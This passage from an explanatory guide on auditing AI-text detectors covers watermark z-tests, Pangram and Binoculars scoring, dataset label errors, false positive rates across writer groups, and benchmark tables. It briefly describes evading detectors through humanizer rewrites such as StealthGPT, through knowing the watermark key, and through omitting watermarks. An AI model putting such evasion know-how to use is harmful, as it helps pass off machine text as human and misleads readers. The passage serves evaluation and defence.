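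Pangram has used EditLens technology since version 3.0. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) says that Pangram 4, released in July 2026, is better at finding the boundaries between human and AI passages and at separating interleaved ones. The commercial models are closed, but the company has released *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, an English-only version that an auditor can download and run. It has 3 billion parameters, while the best model in the EditLens paper has 24 billion. An auditor can use it to learn how such scores behave, but its error rates don't apply to the paid product.

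### Asking a model to rewrite or judge the text

RAIDAR, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on the tendency of language models to leave machine-written prose mostly alone. The detector gives a text to a model with an instruction such as "Refine this for me please" and counts the changes. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) gives the formula:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

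The edit count is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. If a model rewrites "The dog chased the cat" as "The dog chased a cat", changing "the" to "a" takes three edits. The original sentence has 22 characters, including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 3/22, or 0.86. A high similarity suggests that a machine wrote the original.

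According to *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025), a model changes little when it rewrites its own text because the phrasing already has high probability under that model. To guess which model wrote a text, the paper has several models rewrite it and treats the one that changes it least as the most likely author. By the same logic, text polished by a professional copy editor might also come back nearly unchanged, which an auditor could test with published journalism. *Learning to Rewrite* reports that the best threshold often shifts from one kind of text to another. A threshold chosen on student essays may therefore be wrong for news.

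An even simpler method is to ask a model who wrote the text. Zhou and Zhan did this with disaster posts. They added up the model's probabilities of answering "AI" and "HUMAN", and used the "AI" share of that total as the score instead of reading the written answer. The score can therefore be high even when the model was unlikely to give either answer. For example, if "AI" has a probability of 0.03 and "HUMAN" 0.01, the score is 0.75.

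The leading 2026 models seem to be good at this task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models estimate how much of a document was AI-written, and classified it as AI-written if the estimated share was 0.5 or more. The models also had to judge whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, which Pangram doesn't attempt. Accuracy on both questions together had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' general capability. Such a detector depends on its prompt and on a model that its provider may update or withdraw, so an auditor needs to save both the prompt and the model version.

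### Finding a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to text as the model writes it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known scheme. Before each new token is picked, a secret procedure uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, δ. Readers can't see the lists, but over a few hundred tokens the text will contain more green tokens than chance would produce.

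Suppose two words are equally likely and only one is green. With δ = 2, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word started at 99%, though, it would still have a 93% chance of appearing, which the scheme allows by design. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether. Under that rule, a model couldn't write "Joe" after "President" if "Joe" happened to be red there.

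To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag any 200-token text with at least 129 green tokens.

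At a z of 4.2, the chance that an unmarked text would have so many green tokens is about 1 in 90,000 by a bell-curve approximation and about 1 in 75,000 by an exact calculation. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found more false positives in its experiments than the z-test predicted. An auditor should measure the false-positive rate on real human texts instead of deriving it from z.

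A low z doesn't show that a person wrote the text. According to *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), the test starts by assuming only that whoever produced the text didn't know the green and red lists. That is true of a human journalist and of every AI model without this watermark. An auditor should therefore score a watermark detector on texts from the marked model, and report separately that it can't detect text from other models.

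Watermark detection needs the model maker's cooperation. The maker has to add the watermark during generation, then either share the secret key or run the test for the auditor. Sharing the key is risky because anyone who has it can see which words to replace to evade detection. A propagandist who runs an openly available model on private machines can leave the watermark out. The other methods in this section don't need the model maker's help.

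### Why some texts are harder than others

Short texts give every method less evidence. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 1.9 for 40 tokens (roughly 30 words), 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. An unmarked text of 40 tokens would have at least that many green ones about 4% of the time. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double its score. Roughly the same applies to Fast-DetectGPT, since its score is also a total divided by a standard deviation. A stronger watermark helps with short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens by using a generation method that favours green tokens, but they warn that stronger watermarks can make the writing worse. Pangram 3.1 doesn't accept texts of under 75 words, which rules out many social media posts.

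Formulaic prose leaves a writer few choices. A person writing a weather bulletin or a list of safety instructions uses the same words as everyone else, so a likelihood detector may mistake the result for machine text. Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, list bullet points, instructions, technical manuals, reference sections and templated writing among the formats most prone to false positives. A watermark detector tends instead to miss machine text, because the model can't switch to a green word when only one next word makes sense. For newsrooms this matters most with sports results, company earnings and crime bulletins, which people wrote from templates long before chatbots.

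Unfamiliar writing is mainly a problem for trained classifiers. Emi and Spero removed all email from Pangram's training data and tested it on messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as AI-generated. After they trained it on other Enron emails, it made no errors on 1,000 held-out messages. An auditor who tests only familiar kinds of text would therefore miss how the detector behaves on a new kind.

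Likelihood methods only partly avoid this problem. They need no training examples, which Bao and colleagues argue is enough, but the underlying model still has to know the language. Binoculars often classified machine text in languages such as Urdu as human, and Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models it uses were too weak in those languages. A better detector can catch some of the texts that weaker ones miss. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an openly available detector caught 36% of the AI texts in a non-English test set, while Pangram 4 caught 71%.

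### What the number on the screen means

Detectors don't agree on which end of the scale means "AI", and an auditor who mixes them up will get the results backwards.

| Method | What the number is | Sign of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Standard deviations above the expected log-likelihood | High |
| Binoculars | Ratio of log-perplexity to log cross-perplexity | Low |
| RADAR | Probability that a person wrote the text | Low |
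| EditLens | Estimated amount of AI editing, from 0 to 1 | High |
| RAIDAR | Similarity between the text and its rewrite | High |
| Green-list watermark | Standard deviations above the expected green count | High |

Percentages also confuse readers, because Pangram reports a share of the text while some other tools report a probability. Pangram's software splits a document into passages, which it calls windows, and classifies each one. The company's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a 30% score on a ten-page paper means that about three pages look like AI writing, not that there is a 30% chance an AI wrote the paper. The essayist Freddie deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that people take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is 100% certain.

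The share of flagged passages also depends on what counts as flagged. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) ran whole books through Pangram and counted every passage that the software didn't label "Human Written". A book with a fifth of its passages lightly polished by AI would get the same 20% as a book with a fifth written by AI from scratch. Pangram's documentation for programmers lists separate figures for AI-written, AI-assisted and human text, and an auditor should save all three.

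Each window gets its own score, which in Pangram 4 is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted", according to the model card quoted in eesel's *Pangram 4 review*. A window with a 100% probability of being AI-assisted therefore scores 0.5, and so does one split evenly between entirely human and entirely AI. The tool also shows a confidence level of high, medium or low, but according to the card this is not a calibrated probability, so "high" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

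The cut-offs between labels vary too. Pangram 3.3 labels a window human if it scores 0.25 or less. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* used the open EditLens model with a cut-off of 0.16. A score of 0.2 would be "human" in Pangram and "edited" in that EditLens setup, though the two scales may not match exactly.

The score a detector gives the same text can change within days. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026. Two days later it changed how the software divides documents of more than 450 words, without altering the underlying model. Three days after that, a bug fix changed fewer than 3% of predictions. An 800-word article could have received three different percentages in one week, so a screenshot of a score is weak evidence unless it shows the date and version.

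## Collecting test texts whose authorship is known

An auditor can get AI-written test texts by asking a model to write them. Texts known to be human-written are harder to find, since anything published after 2022 may be partly AI-written. The auditor can use writing from before capable models existed, or ask people to write new texts and keep a record of how they wrote them.

Texts generated for the audit cost little, but they reflect the auditor's choice of model, prompt and settings. Old writing is plentiful and often free, though a detector may have been trained on it. Recorded writing is current, but collecting it is slow and yields small sets.

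### Having models write the texts

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built one of the largest public test sets this way. They started with about 2,000 human documents from each of eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts. They put each document's title into a prompt, such as "Write a recipe for" followed by the name of the dish, and gave the prompt to 11 models, so each AI text has the same subject as a human one. The set has 14,971 human documents and 509,014 AI texts. Copies edited to test whether detectors can be evaded bring the total to more than six million.

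Dugan and colleagues also varied how the software picked each word. It took either the model's most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, and with open models it could also penalise tokens that had already appeared. With its threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, Binoculars caught all the news articles that GPT-4 wrote using the most likely tokens, but only 0.1% of those that the open model Mistral wrote with random picks and the penalty. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 24.8% of those from the basic version of MPT, another open model. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT on its usual settings would have missed these failures.

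Developers can also train their detectors on a public test set. To limit this, Dugan and colleagues withheld the labels for 10% of RAID, and their leaderboard lists detectors separately if the makers report training on the rest. RAID's age is now a bigger problem, because the newest models it covers are GPT-4 and its contemporaries. An auditor in 2026 can borrow the design but should generate new texts.

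All of RAID's AI texts began with a model, but many AI texts in real use begin as a person's draft. *ARB*, a test set released in July (Perrone and Romano, 2026), covers both cases. Its human texts are 600 BBC news articles, 600 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 600 web pages, each 150 to 500 words long. For every human text, four small open models each produced a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text and a rewrite of the model's own new text. The prompts specified fluent rewrites that kept the facts, and they did not mention detectors.

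Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human originals and counted how many of the other versions it caught:

| Detector | New AI text | AI rewrite of human text | AI rewrite of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |

Whether 15.1% is a bad result depends on the claim the auditor wrote down at the start. If a reporter's own story still counts as human after a chatbot has polished it, the auditor wants that number to be low. If any AI rewriting makes it count as AI text, Binoculars missed most of it. An auditor can't measure how a detector treats polished stories using a test set that contains only text AI wrote from scratch.

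The matching in ARB is good but not perfect. The models changed the human texts more than they changed their own, which could explain part of the gap between the last two columns. The human originals average 297 words, while the three AI versions average between 210 and 237. The four models have only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Perrone and Romano tested no commercial detector. They also kept 145 faulty outputs out of 21,600, mostly very short texts, with a few refusals. Before running any detector, an auditor should decide whether to drop such texts, because deciding afterwards makes it easy to improve a score.

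### Mistakes in ready-made test sets

An auditor who downloads an existing test set saves time but takes on its errors. *DetectRL* (2024) is a popular benchmark built from academic papers, news, stories and reviews. It has 11,200 human texts and 11,200 texts that models wrote from a plain prompt, plus many altered versions of both. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) reports that some of DetectRL's AI texts still contain phrases a chatbot uses to address its user, such as an opening "Sure!". A detector could learn to look for that word and do well on the benchmark, but it would then fail on propaganda, because anyone publishing a fake article would delete the word. The same team has released a cleaned version of the benchmark.

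Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found a worse fault. Two of DetectRL's prepared splits, the subsets that researchers download for training and testing, label 33% of the human texts as machine-written. Suppose a split has 300 human texts and 300 AI texts, and 100 of the human texts carry the wrong label. A perfect detector would catch all 300 AI texts but appear to have caught only 300 of the 400 texts labeled as AI, or 75%. A detector trained on the split would also be trained to classify a third of human texts as machine-written. Shill and Nandi avoided the problem by using the raw files. Reading 50 random texts under each label would probably have exposed it.

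Wrong labels matter most when a detector's claimed error rate is very low. When the detector Binoculars was new, its developers reported that it caught over 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts. A researcher at the Mozilla Foundation re-tested it on a public set of 990,000 human texts and 340,000 AI texts. It caught 43% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the human ones.

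The researcher sent these results to Abhimanyu Hans, the lead developer. Hans pointed out that many of the AI texts came from older models such as GPT-2, which could explain the misses but not the false positives. He suggested that some texts might not be in English, but a quick look found only English. He also suggested that Binoculars works best on about 256 tokens, so the researcher dropped the shorter texts and cut the longer ones to roughly that length. The false positive rate fell to 0.4%, still 40 times the claimed figure.

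Each result could be right for the texts it was measured on. But a rate of 0.01% is very hard to confirm with a set that nobody has checked by hand. If one in 1,000 of the "human" texts had come from a model, and Binoculars had flagged 43% of those, the bad labels alone would have produced an apparent false positive rate of 0.04%. Label errors would have to be far more common to explain all of Mozilla's result, and nothing suggests that they were. The test is now mainly of historical interest, since the detector and the models whose text it was meant to detect are several generations old.

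### Old texts as proof of human authorship

An auditor doesn't need to investigate whether a person wrote an article from 2015, because no model of the time could have written it. The auditor can therefore run a detector on an archive of such articles and count every flag as a false positive.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* draws on 71 crawls of the web between 2019 and 2026, and treats pages from the 30 crawls before January 2022 as human-written. The researchers had used benchmark texts to set the threshold of Pangram's open model so that it flagged 1% of human writing in English. At the same threshold, the model flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, far more than an auditor relying on the benchmark would have expected. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page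 templates.

They also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. Neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged in the same sample. This supports the assumption behind the method, because if many of those 1,593 pages had contained early machine text, Pangram 4 should have caught some of it.

Smaller archives work too. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a test on seven years of reading responses from a university course. Pangram rated all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT as human-written. Fifty of those came from the autumn 2022 term, and ChatGPT appeared that November, so a strict auditor would count only the other 228. The whole test, including 300 later responses, cost about $30, or five cents per text.

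Auditors can use text written before ChatGPT to measure a detector's false positives, but not how much AI writing it misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram had very low false positive rates on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT, when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Pangram's rate was much higher when its "mixed" label counted too. For later essays, the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI, so they couldn't count the AI-written essays that the detectors missed.

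### The audit of Reddit and YouTube comments

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) also used old text in a large test of detectors on political discussion, *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, presented at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. They reasoned that almost nobody could have posted AI text before OpenAI made GPT-2 public, so a good detector should flag close to 0% of earlier posts.

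The auditors gathered 60,000 comments on YouTube news videos from CNN, MSNBC and Fox News, and about 450,000 Reddit comments from forums for Democrats and Republicans and from r/BlackPeopleTwitter. They used only comments of more than 50 tokens because the detectors did even worse on shorter ones. Besides RADAR, Binoculars and RAIDAR, they tested Ghostbuster, a classifier that uses word probabilities from several weaker language models. They trained RAIDAR and Ghostbuster themselves and adjusted both to flag 1% of human texts in their original test data. The table shows the percentage of 2019 comments that each detector flagged, with 95% confidence intervals. The audit has no Binoculars figures for the general YouTube comments.

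| Detector | Democrats | Republicans | BlackPeopleTwitter | CNN | MSNBC | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5 ± 3.9 | 40.0 ± 4.2 | 72.9 ± 3.8 | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 69.2 ± 4.1 | 65.6 ± 3.3 |
| Binoculars | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 14.6 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 3.8 | – | – | – |
| RAIDAR | 17.9 ± 3.4 | 11.2 ± 2.9 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 13.9 ± 2.3 | 16.9 ± 4.7 | 14.8 ± 1.5 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3 ± 2.9 | 18.1 ± 3.3 | 12.5 ± 2.8 | 17.3 ± 2.4 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 18.6 ± 1.7 |

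A platform that hid every comment RADAR flagged would have hidden most of what people wrote. Even the lowest figure, RAIDAR's 8.7%, is almost nine times the rate that Dutta and colleagues had set. The detectors flagged similar shares of comments from 2024, and they made so many errors on the 2019 comments that we can't tell how many of the later flags were correct. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors like these aren't ready for real use on social media. That seems right for these four, but they are all research tools. The audit included no commercial detector, so it doesn't show whether a platform could use Pangram or GPTZero.

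The dates are also a problem, because the paper gives its cutoff as 1 January 2019 but its tables describe comments from 2019, the year OpenAI presented GPT-2. Hardly anyone can have been posting GPT-2's output on political forums that year, so correcting for this would probably barely change the rates. But comments from 2018 would have removed the doubt without any drawback.

#### Does politics affect the verdict?

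Dutta and colleagues also claim that the detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal than conservative discussion, but their own table only partly supports this. On Reddit, RADAR and RAIDAR flagged Democrats' comments clearly more often than Republicans'. Binoculars flagged the two almost equally, with a gap of 0.6 points and a margin of error of about three points on each figure. Ghostbuster flagged Republicans' comments more often.

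The YouTube results are no more consistent. Dutta and colleagues count CNN and MSNBC as liberal and Fox News as conservative. Ghostbuster flagged more MSNBC comments than Fox comments, the reverse of its lean on Reddit, but both Ghostbuster and RAIDAR flagged slightly fewer CNN comments than Fox comments. RADAR's big gap on Reddit shrinks on YouTube to less than the margin of error.

So the detectors treat some forums differently, but the differences have no common political direction. RADAR's 22-point gap on Reddit is large enough to need an explanation, and politics is only one possible explanation. Comments in the two forums may also differ in length, topic or tone, and the audit doesn't match them on any of these. To test for political bias, an auditor could compare comments of similar length about the same news event.

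The evidence about minority groups is similarly mixed. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter most often of the three Reddit forums, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it least often. Posting in that forum also doesn't reveal a person's race. Dutta and colleagues also examined 1,651 YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of those from 2019, compared with 17% to 21% of general comments on the same channels. This clear gap relates to the topic of the comments, not the identity of the people who wrote them.

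#### Retraining on the mistakes

To reduce RAIDAR's false positives, Dutta and colleagues retrained it on human posts it had wrongly flagged. They first trained it on old human posts and AI paraphrases of the same posts, then ran it on a larger pool of old posts. Because these were also human-written, every flag was an error, and nobody had to label anything by hand. They added the half of the errors with the highest confidence to the training data as human-written and trained RAIDAR again. The method resembles Pangram's hard negative mining, but it doesn't add an AI-written counterpart for each new human text.

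The share of 2019 YouTube comments that RAIDAR flagged fell from 13.9% to 11.0% for CNN, from 16.9% to 15.3% for MSNBC and from 14.8% to 9.3% for Fox News. Only the last drop is clearly larger than the margin of error. The same method worked far better in earlier research on a classifier for Covid-19 misinformation, where it cut the false positive rate on pre-pandemic posts from 14.3% to 0.2%. The method may help RAIDAR less because RAIDAR classifies a text by how much a model changes it, and new training examples don't alter that measurement.

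The results tables don't report how much AI text RAIDAR still caught after retraining, and an auditor should ask for that number too.

### Why an archive can flatter a detector

Old text is a weaker test for a detector trained on a lot of it. Pangram told Straight Arrow News (*Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags*) that it trained its detector on human text written before 2021. Some of the public web pages in an archive test may be in that training data, and any that aren't still resemble the text Pangram used to correct the detector's mistakes. Two false positives in 20,100 pages is an excellent result, but it may not hold for what people publish in 2026.

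Detectors are less likely to have trained on texts from private archives. A newspaper could supply unpublished drafts from 2018, and a university could supply old essays that never went online. The auditor should still ask the detector's maker what it trained on, since companies can license private text. The research detectors in the Reddit audit probably gained little from having trained on the test texts, and their error rates were high anyway.

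No archive can show how people write now. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth worries about writers who have picked up habits from the AI text they read. A journalist who has started using phrases common in chatbot output may get a false positive in 2026 on an article much like one that passed in 2019. The names and subjects in the news also change. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* allowed for such changes by letting each detector's error rates shift once after 2021. The study had to assume the size of the shift because it had no recent pages of known authorship to measure it with.

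### Recording how people write

To get recent text that is known to be human, auditors need to collect evidence of how it was written. AITDNA, a 2026 dataset that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used for comparison, contains 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors. They wrote 95 without AI and 258 with a current language model, while software recorded which words came from the model. In half of the co-written texts, the model produced at least 77% of the tokens. Pangram's open model flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%.

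A record like this lets the auditor decide how much AI involvement makes a text AI-written. One auditor might draw the line at 10% of the words and another at 50%, and both could use the same data. Other test sets usually build that choice into their labels without stating it. Perrone and Romano also report that the dataset's creators found that artificial mixtures such as DetectRL's differ from real co-writing in how much of the text is AI-written and how often the text switches between human and AI authorship.

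The drawback is the small sample. AITDNA's 95 purely human texts are too few to measure a false positive rate below 1%, and none of them is a news story. To test a newsroom's detector, an auditor could pay reporters to write short articles on assigned topics in an editor that saves every keystroke.

Ordinary version histories are a simpler substitute. Reagle required students to link to the version history of their writing and reviewed how the drafts developed. A history that shows a paragraph growing over an hour, with false starts and deletions, is good evidence that a person composed it. But it isn't conclusive, since someone can slowly retype a chatbot's answer from another screen. An auditor building a test set can ask people to write in a supervised room, which a teacher running a whole course usually can't do.

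### Non-native writers and other groups

A detector can have a low false positive rate overall but a high one for some groups of writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Shill and Nandi's summary, the false positive rates were above 60%. This is probably because people writing in a second language tend to use a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable to a language model.

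In response to this result, Emi and Spero kept the 91 essays out of Pangram's training data and reported that Pangram flagged none of them. They reported that GPTZero's updated model flagged seven (7.7%), or one if "possible AI content" didn't count as a flag. Pangram now reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, against 0.01% in general, and considers the difference insignificant. All of these figures come from Pangram, and the 91 essays have been famous since 2023, so an outside auditor needs other texts.

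According to Requarth, researchers in Brussels tested Pangram on 40 master's theses that non-native English speakers had submitted to the researchers' own faculty before 2019, and Pangram flagged none. If Pangram made mistakes at the rate Liang and colleagues found in 2023, it would have flagged about 24. The test therefore rules out a problem on anything like that scale.

An error-free result on 40 theses can't show that the problem is gone. A detector that wrongly flagged 7% of such theses would still make no errors on 40 of them about one time in 18. Forty theses are also too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from the 0.032% that Pangram reports. They all come from one faculty, and a thesis is long, formal and usually revised with a supervisor, unlike a 150-word post by someone still learning English. Because the theses date from before 2019, the doubts about old text apply to them too.

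*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an August 2026 overview from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, mentions another test that found no false positives, on 160 genuine student assignments. It still concludes that false positive rates vary widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, and are highest for students who learned English later.

A much larger study shows how wide that range can be among research detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used records from Wordvice, an academic English editing company that employs one of the three. They had 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each with the version a native-speaking editor had corrected. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the 13 detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. RADAR flagged 88% and Binoculars none.

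Because each pair has the same author and content, Park and colleagues could isolate the effect of the wording. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the versions edited into more fluent English, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 17% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether any of these detectors is biased against non-native writers. It also tested no commercial tools.

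Binoculars flagged none of the academic manuscripts but 15% to 21% of the old Reddit comments, which is a good reason to test several kinds of writing. Length may explain much of the difference, since half of the manuscripts had 950 words or more and many of the comments had far fewer.

Other groups have had less attention. Straight Arrow News mentions a 2025 study in which some detectors flagged neurodivergent writers more often than other writers. The study tested OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector but not Pangram. Nobody can list in advance every group that might be at risk. Liam Dugan, who led the work on RAID, told Requarth that most people may never get a false positive, while others get a disproportionate share because they happen to write like AI.

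An auditor can look for writers whose work a detector repeatedly flags by mistake by collecting several texts from each person. If a detector wrongly flags ten of 1,000 texts by 200 people, its false positive rate is 1% whether the errors fall on ten writers or on two. But if they fall on two, each article those writers submit would probably lead to an accusation.

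## Measuring errors and turning them into consequences

The auditor runs the detector on texts of known authorship, then counts the human texts it flagged and the AI texts it missed. Detector makers often combine these two counts into one percentage. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, the researcher Brian Jabarian describes detector websites that claim 99% success.

Even a true claim of "99% accurate" leaves out how a tool's mistakes divide between missed AI texts and wrongly flagged human ones, which a buyer needs to know. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes on a test of 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. It is 99% accurate whether it missed 20 AI texts and flagged no human ones, or caught every AI text and wrongly flagged 20 human ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%.

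### Why a good AUROC can hide a useless tool

Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy because it doesn't depend on the mix of human and AI texts or on the choice of threshold. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, including rates too high for practical use, such as flagging half of all human writing.

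Two tools can have the same AUROC but very different true positive rates (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Suppose an auditor tries two tools on 100 human texts and 100 AI texts. Tool A scores ten of the human texts above every AI text and the other 90 below every AI text. A random AI text therefore scores higher than a random human text 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But to flag at most one human text in 100, the auditor has to set the threshold above nine of those ten human texts, and so above all the AI texts. Tool A's TPR at 1% FPR is therefore zero. Tool B scores 90 of the AI texts above every human text and the other ten below every human text. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its TPR at 1% FPR is 90%.

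Real detectors show milder versions of this. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) reports pairs of detectors with similar AUROCs in which one detector did better at low false positive rates (FPRs). Fast-DetectGPT caught only 30.8% of the AI rewrites of human text in Perrone and Romano's benchmark at 1% FPR, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.874. The two measures can also rank tools differently. On text that AI wrote from scratch, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983), but Binoculars caught slightly more at 1% FPR.

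For a tool that may lead to accusations, the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate is the better measure, but it is more fragile because a few texts can determine the threshold. Perrone and Romano compared each model's output with 600 human texts at a time, so the threshold depended on the six highest-scoring human texts. An auditor should set the threshold on one batch of human texts and measure errors on another. Shill and Nandi did this with nine detectors and a target false positive rate of 1%. The detectors flagged 1.1% and 0.9% of the held-out human texts in two benchmarks, but the thresholds worked only for unedited writing.

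### A test of four detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and his colleague Alex Imas ran their own benchmark of Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa-based classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output.

Jabarian and Imas gathered 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and about the same length. They also put the AI texts through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors.

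The companies don't disclose how they choose their thresholds, so for the main comparison Jabarian and Imas gave each tool the threshold that maximised TPR minus FPR (Youden's J) in each genre. In the table, long texts are novel excerpts (averaging 967 words) and résumés (790), medium texts are news (460) and blogs (199), and short texts are restaurant reviews (133) and Amazon reviews (80). The ranges cover the different genres and AI models.

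| Detector | Length | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AI texts missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Long | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | Medium | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0–3.7% |
| Pangram | Short | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0–5.0% |
| Originality.ai | Long | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.6% | 2.4–9.9% |
| Originality.ai | Medium | 0–0.3% | 0–2.1% | 2.3–7.4% |
| Originality.ai | Short | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 3.5–20.7% |
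| GPTZero | Long | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 26–77% |
| GPTZero | Medium | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 35–59% |
| GPTZero | Short | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% | 56–68% |
| RoBERTa | Long | 53–69% | 0.5–22% | 15–48% |
| RoBERTa | Medium | 65–78% | 6–29% | 16–95% |
| RoBERTa | Short | 31–52% | 17–51% | 23–58% |

All three commercial tools did well on unaltered text, and all did worse on short texts than on long ones. They differed much more on AI texts altered with StealthGPT. GPTZero missed about half or more of these in most genres, while Pangram still caught at least 95%.

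Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to count the errors, which makes every tool look more accurate than it is. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and no ordinary user would know to set these values. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human texts and GPTZero flagged about 14, but GPTZero missed fewer AI texts than Pangram for three of the four models. Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, even though its AUROC on that model's texts was at least 0.98 in every genre.

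Jabarian and Imas also tested detectors on about 160 human "stubs" of under 50 words and about as many from each AI model. They left out Originality.ai because it rejected some stubs as too short. Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human stubs in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Pangram missed 22% of the news stubs by Claude Opus 4, but the percentages suggest that there were only nine of these, which would mean it missed two. Some stubs may also have been too easy to identify. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write an offensive joke, which readers could recognise as AI-generated without a detector.

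#### What the test leaves out

The detectors and AI models date from 2025. The texts are in English, half of the human ones are excerpts from novels, and none is a social media post or a piece of known disinformation. Every AI text began as model output, so the test gives little evidence of how detectors would treat a reporter's own draft tidied by a chatbot. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), which studied text that people and models wrote together, found high false positive rates even for Pangram, particularly under definitions of AI text that don't depend on which words the model produced.

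The human texts came from well-known public datasets, which detector makers may have used for training. StealthGPT is only one humanizer, so an auditor shouldn't take the last column of the table as a general measure of resistance to evasion. Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* quotes a study in which more than 96% of humanized rewrites got past both Pangram and GPTZero.

### Choosing the tolerated error rate first

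A threshold of 0.5 means different things in different tools. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, the 2024 benchmark, in which Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.3% of human texts as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. LLMDet flagged 75% at 0.95.

Jabarian and Imas propose that buyers set a policy cap instead. A policy cap is the highest error rate that the buyer will tolerate, chosen before comparing any tools. For a cap on false positives, the tester adjusts each detector's threshold until its FPR is at or below the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses:

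| Detector | AI texts missed with a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

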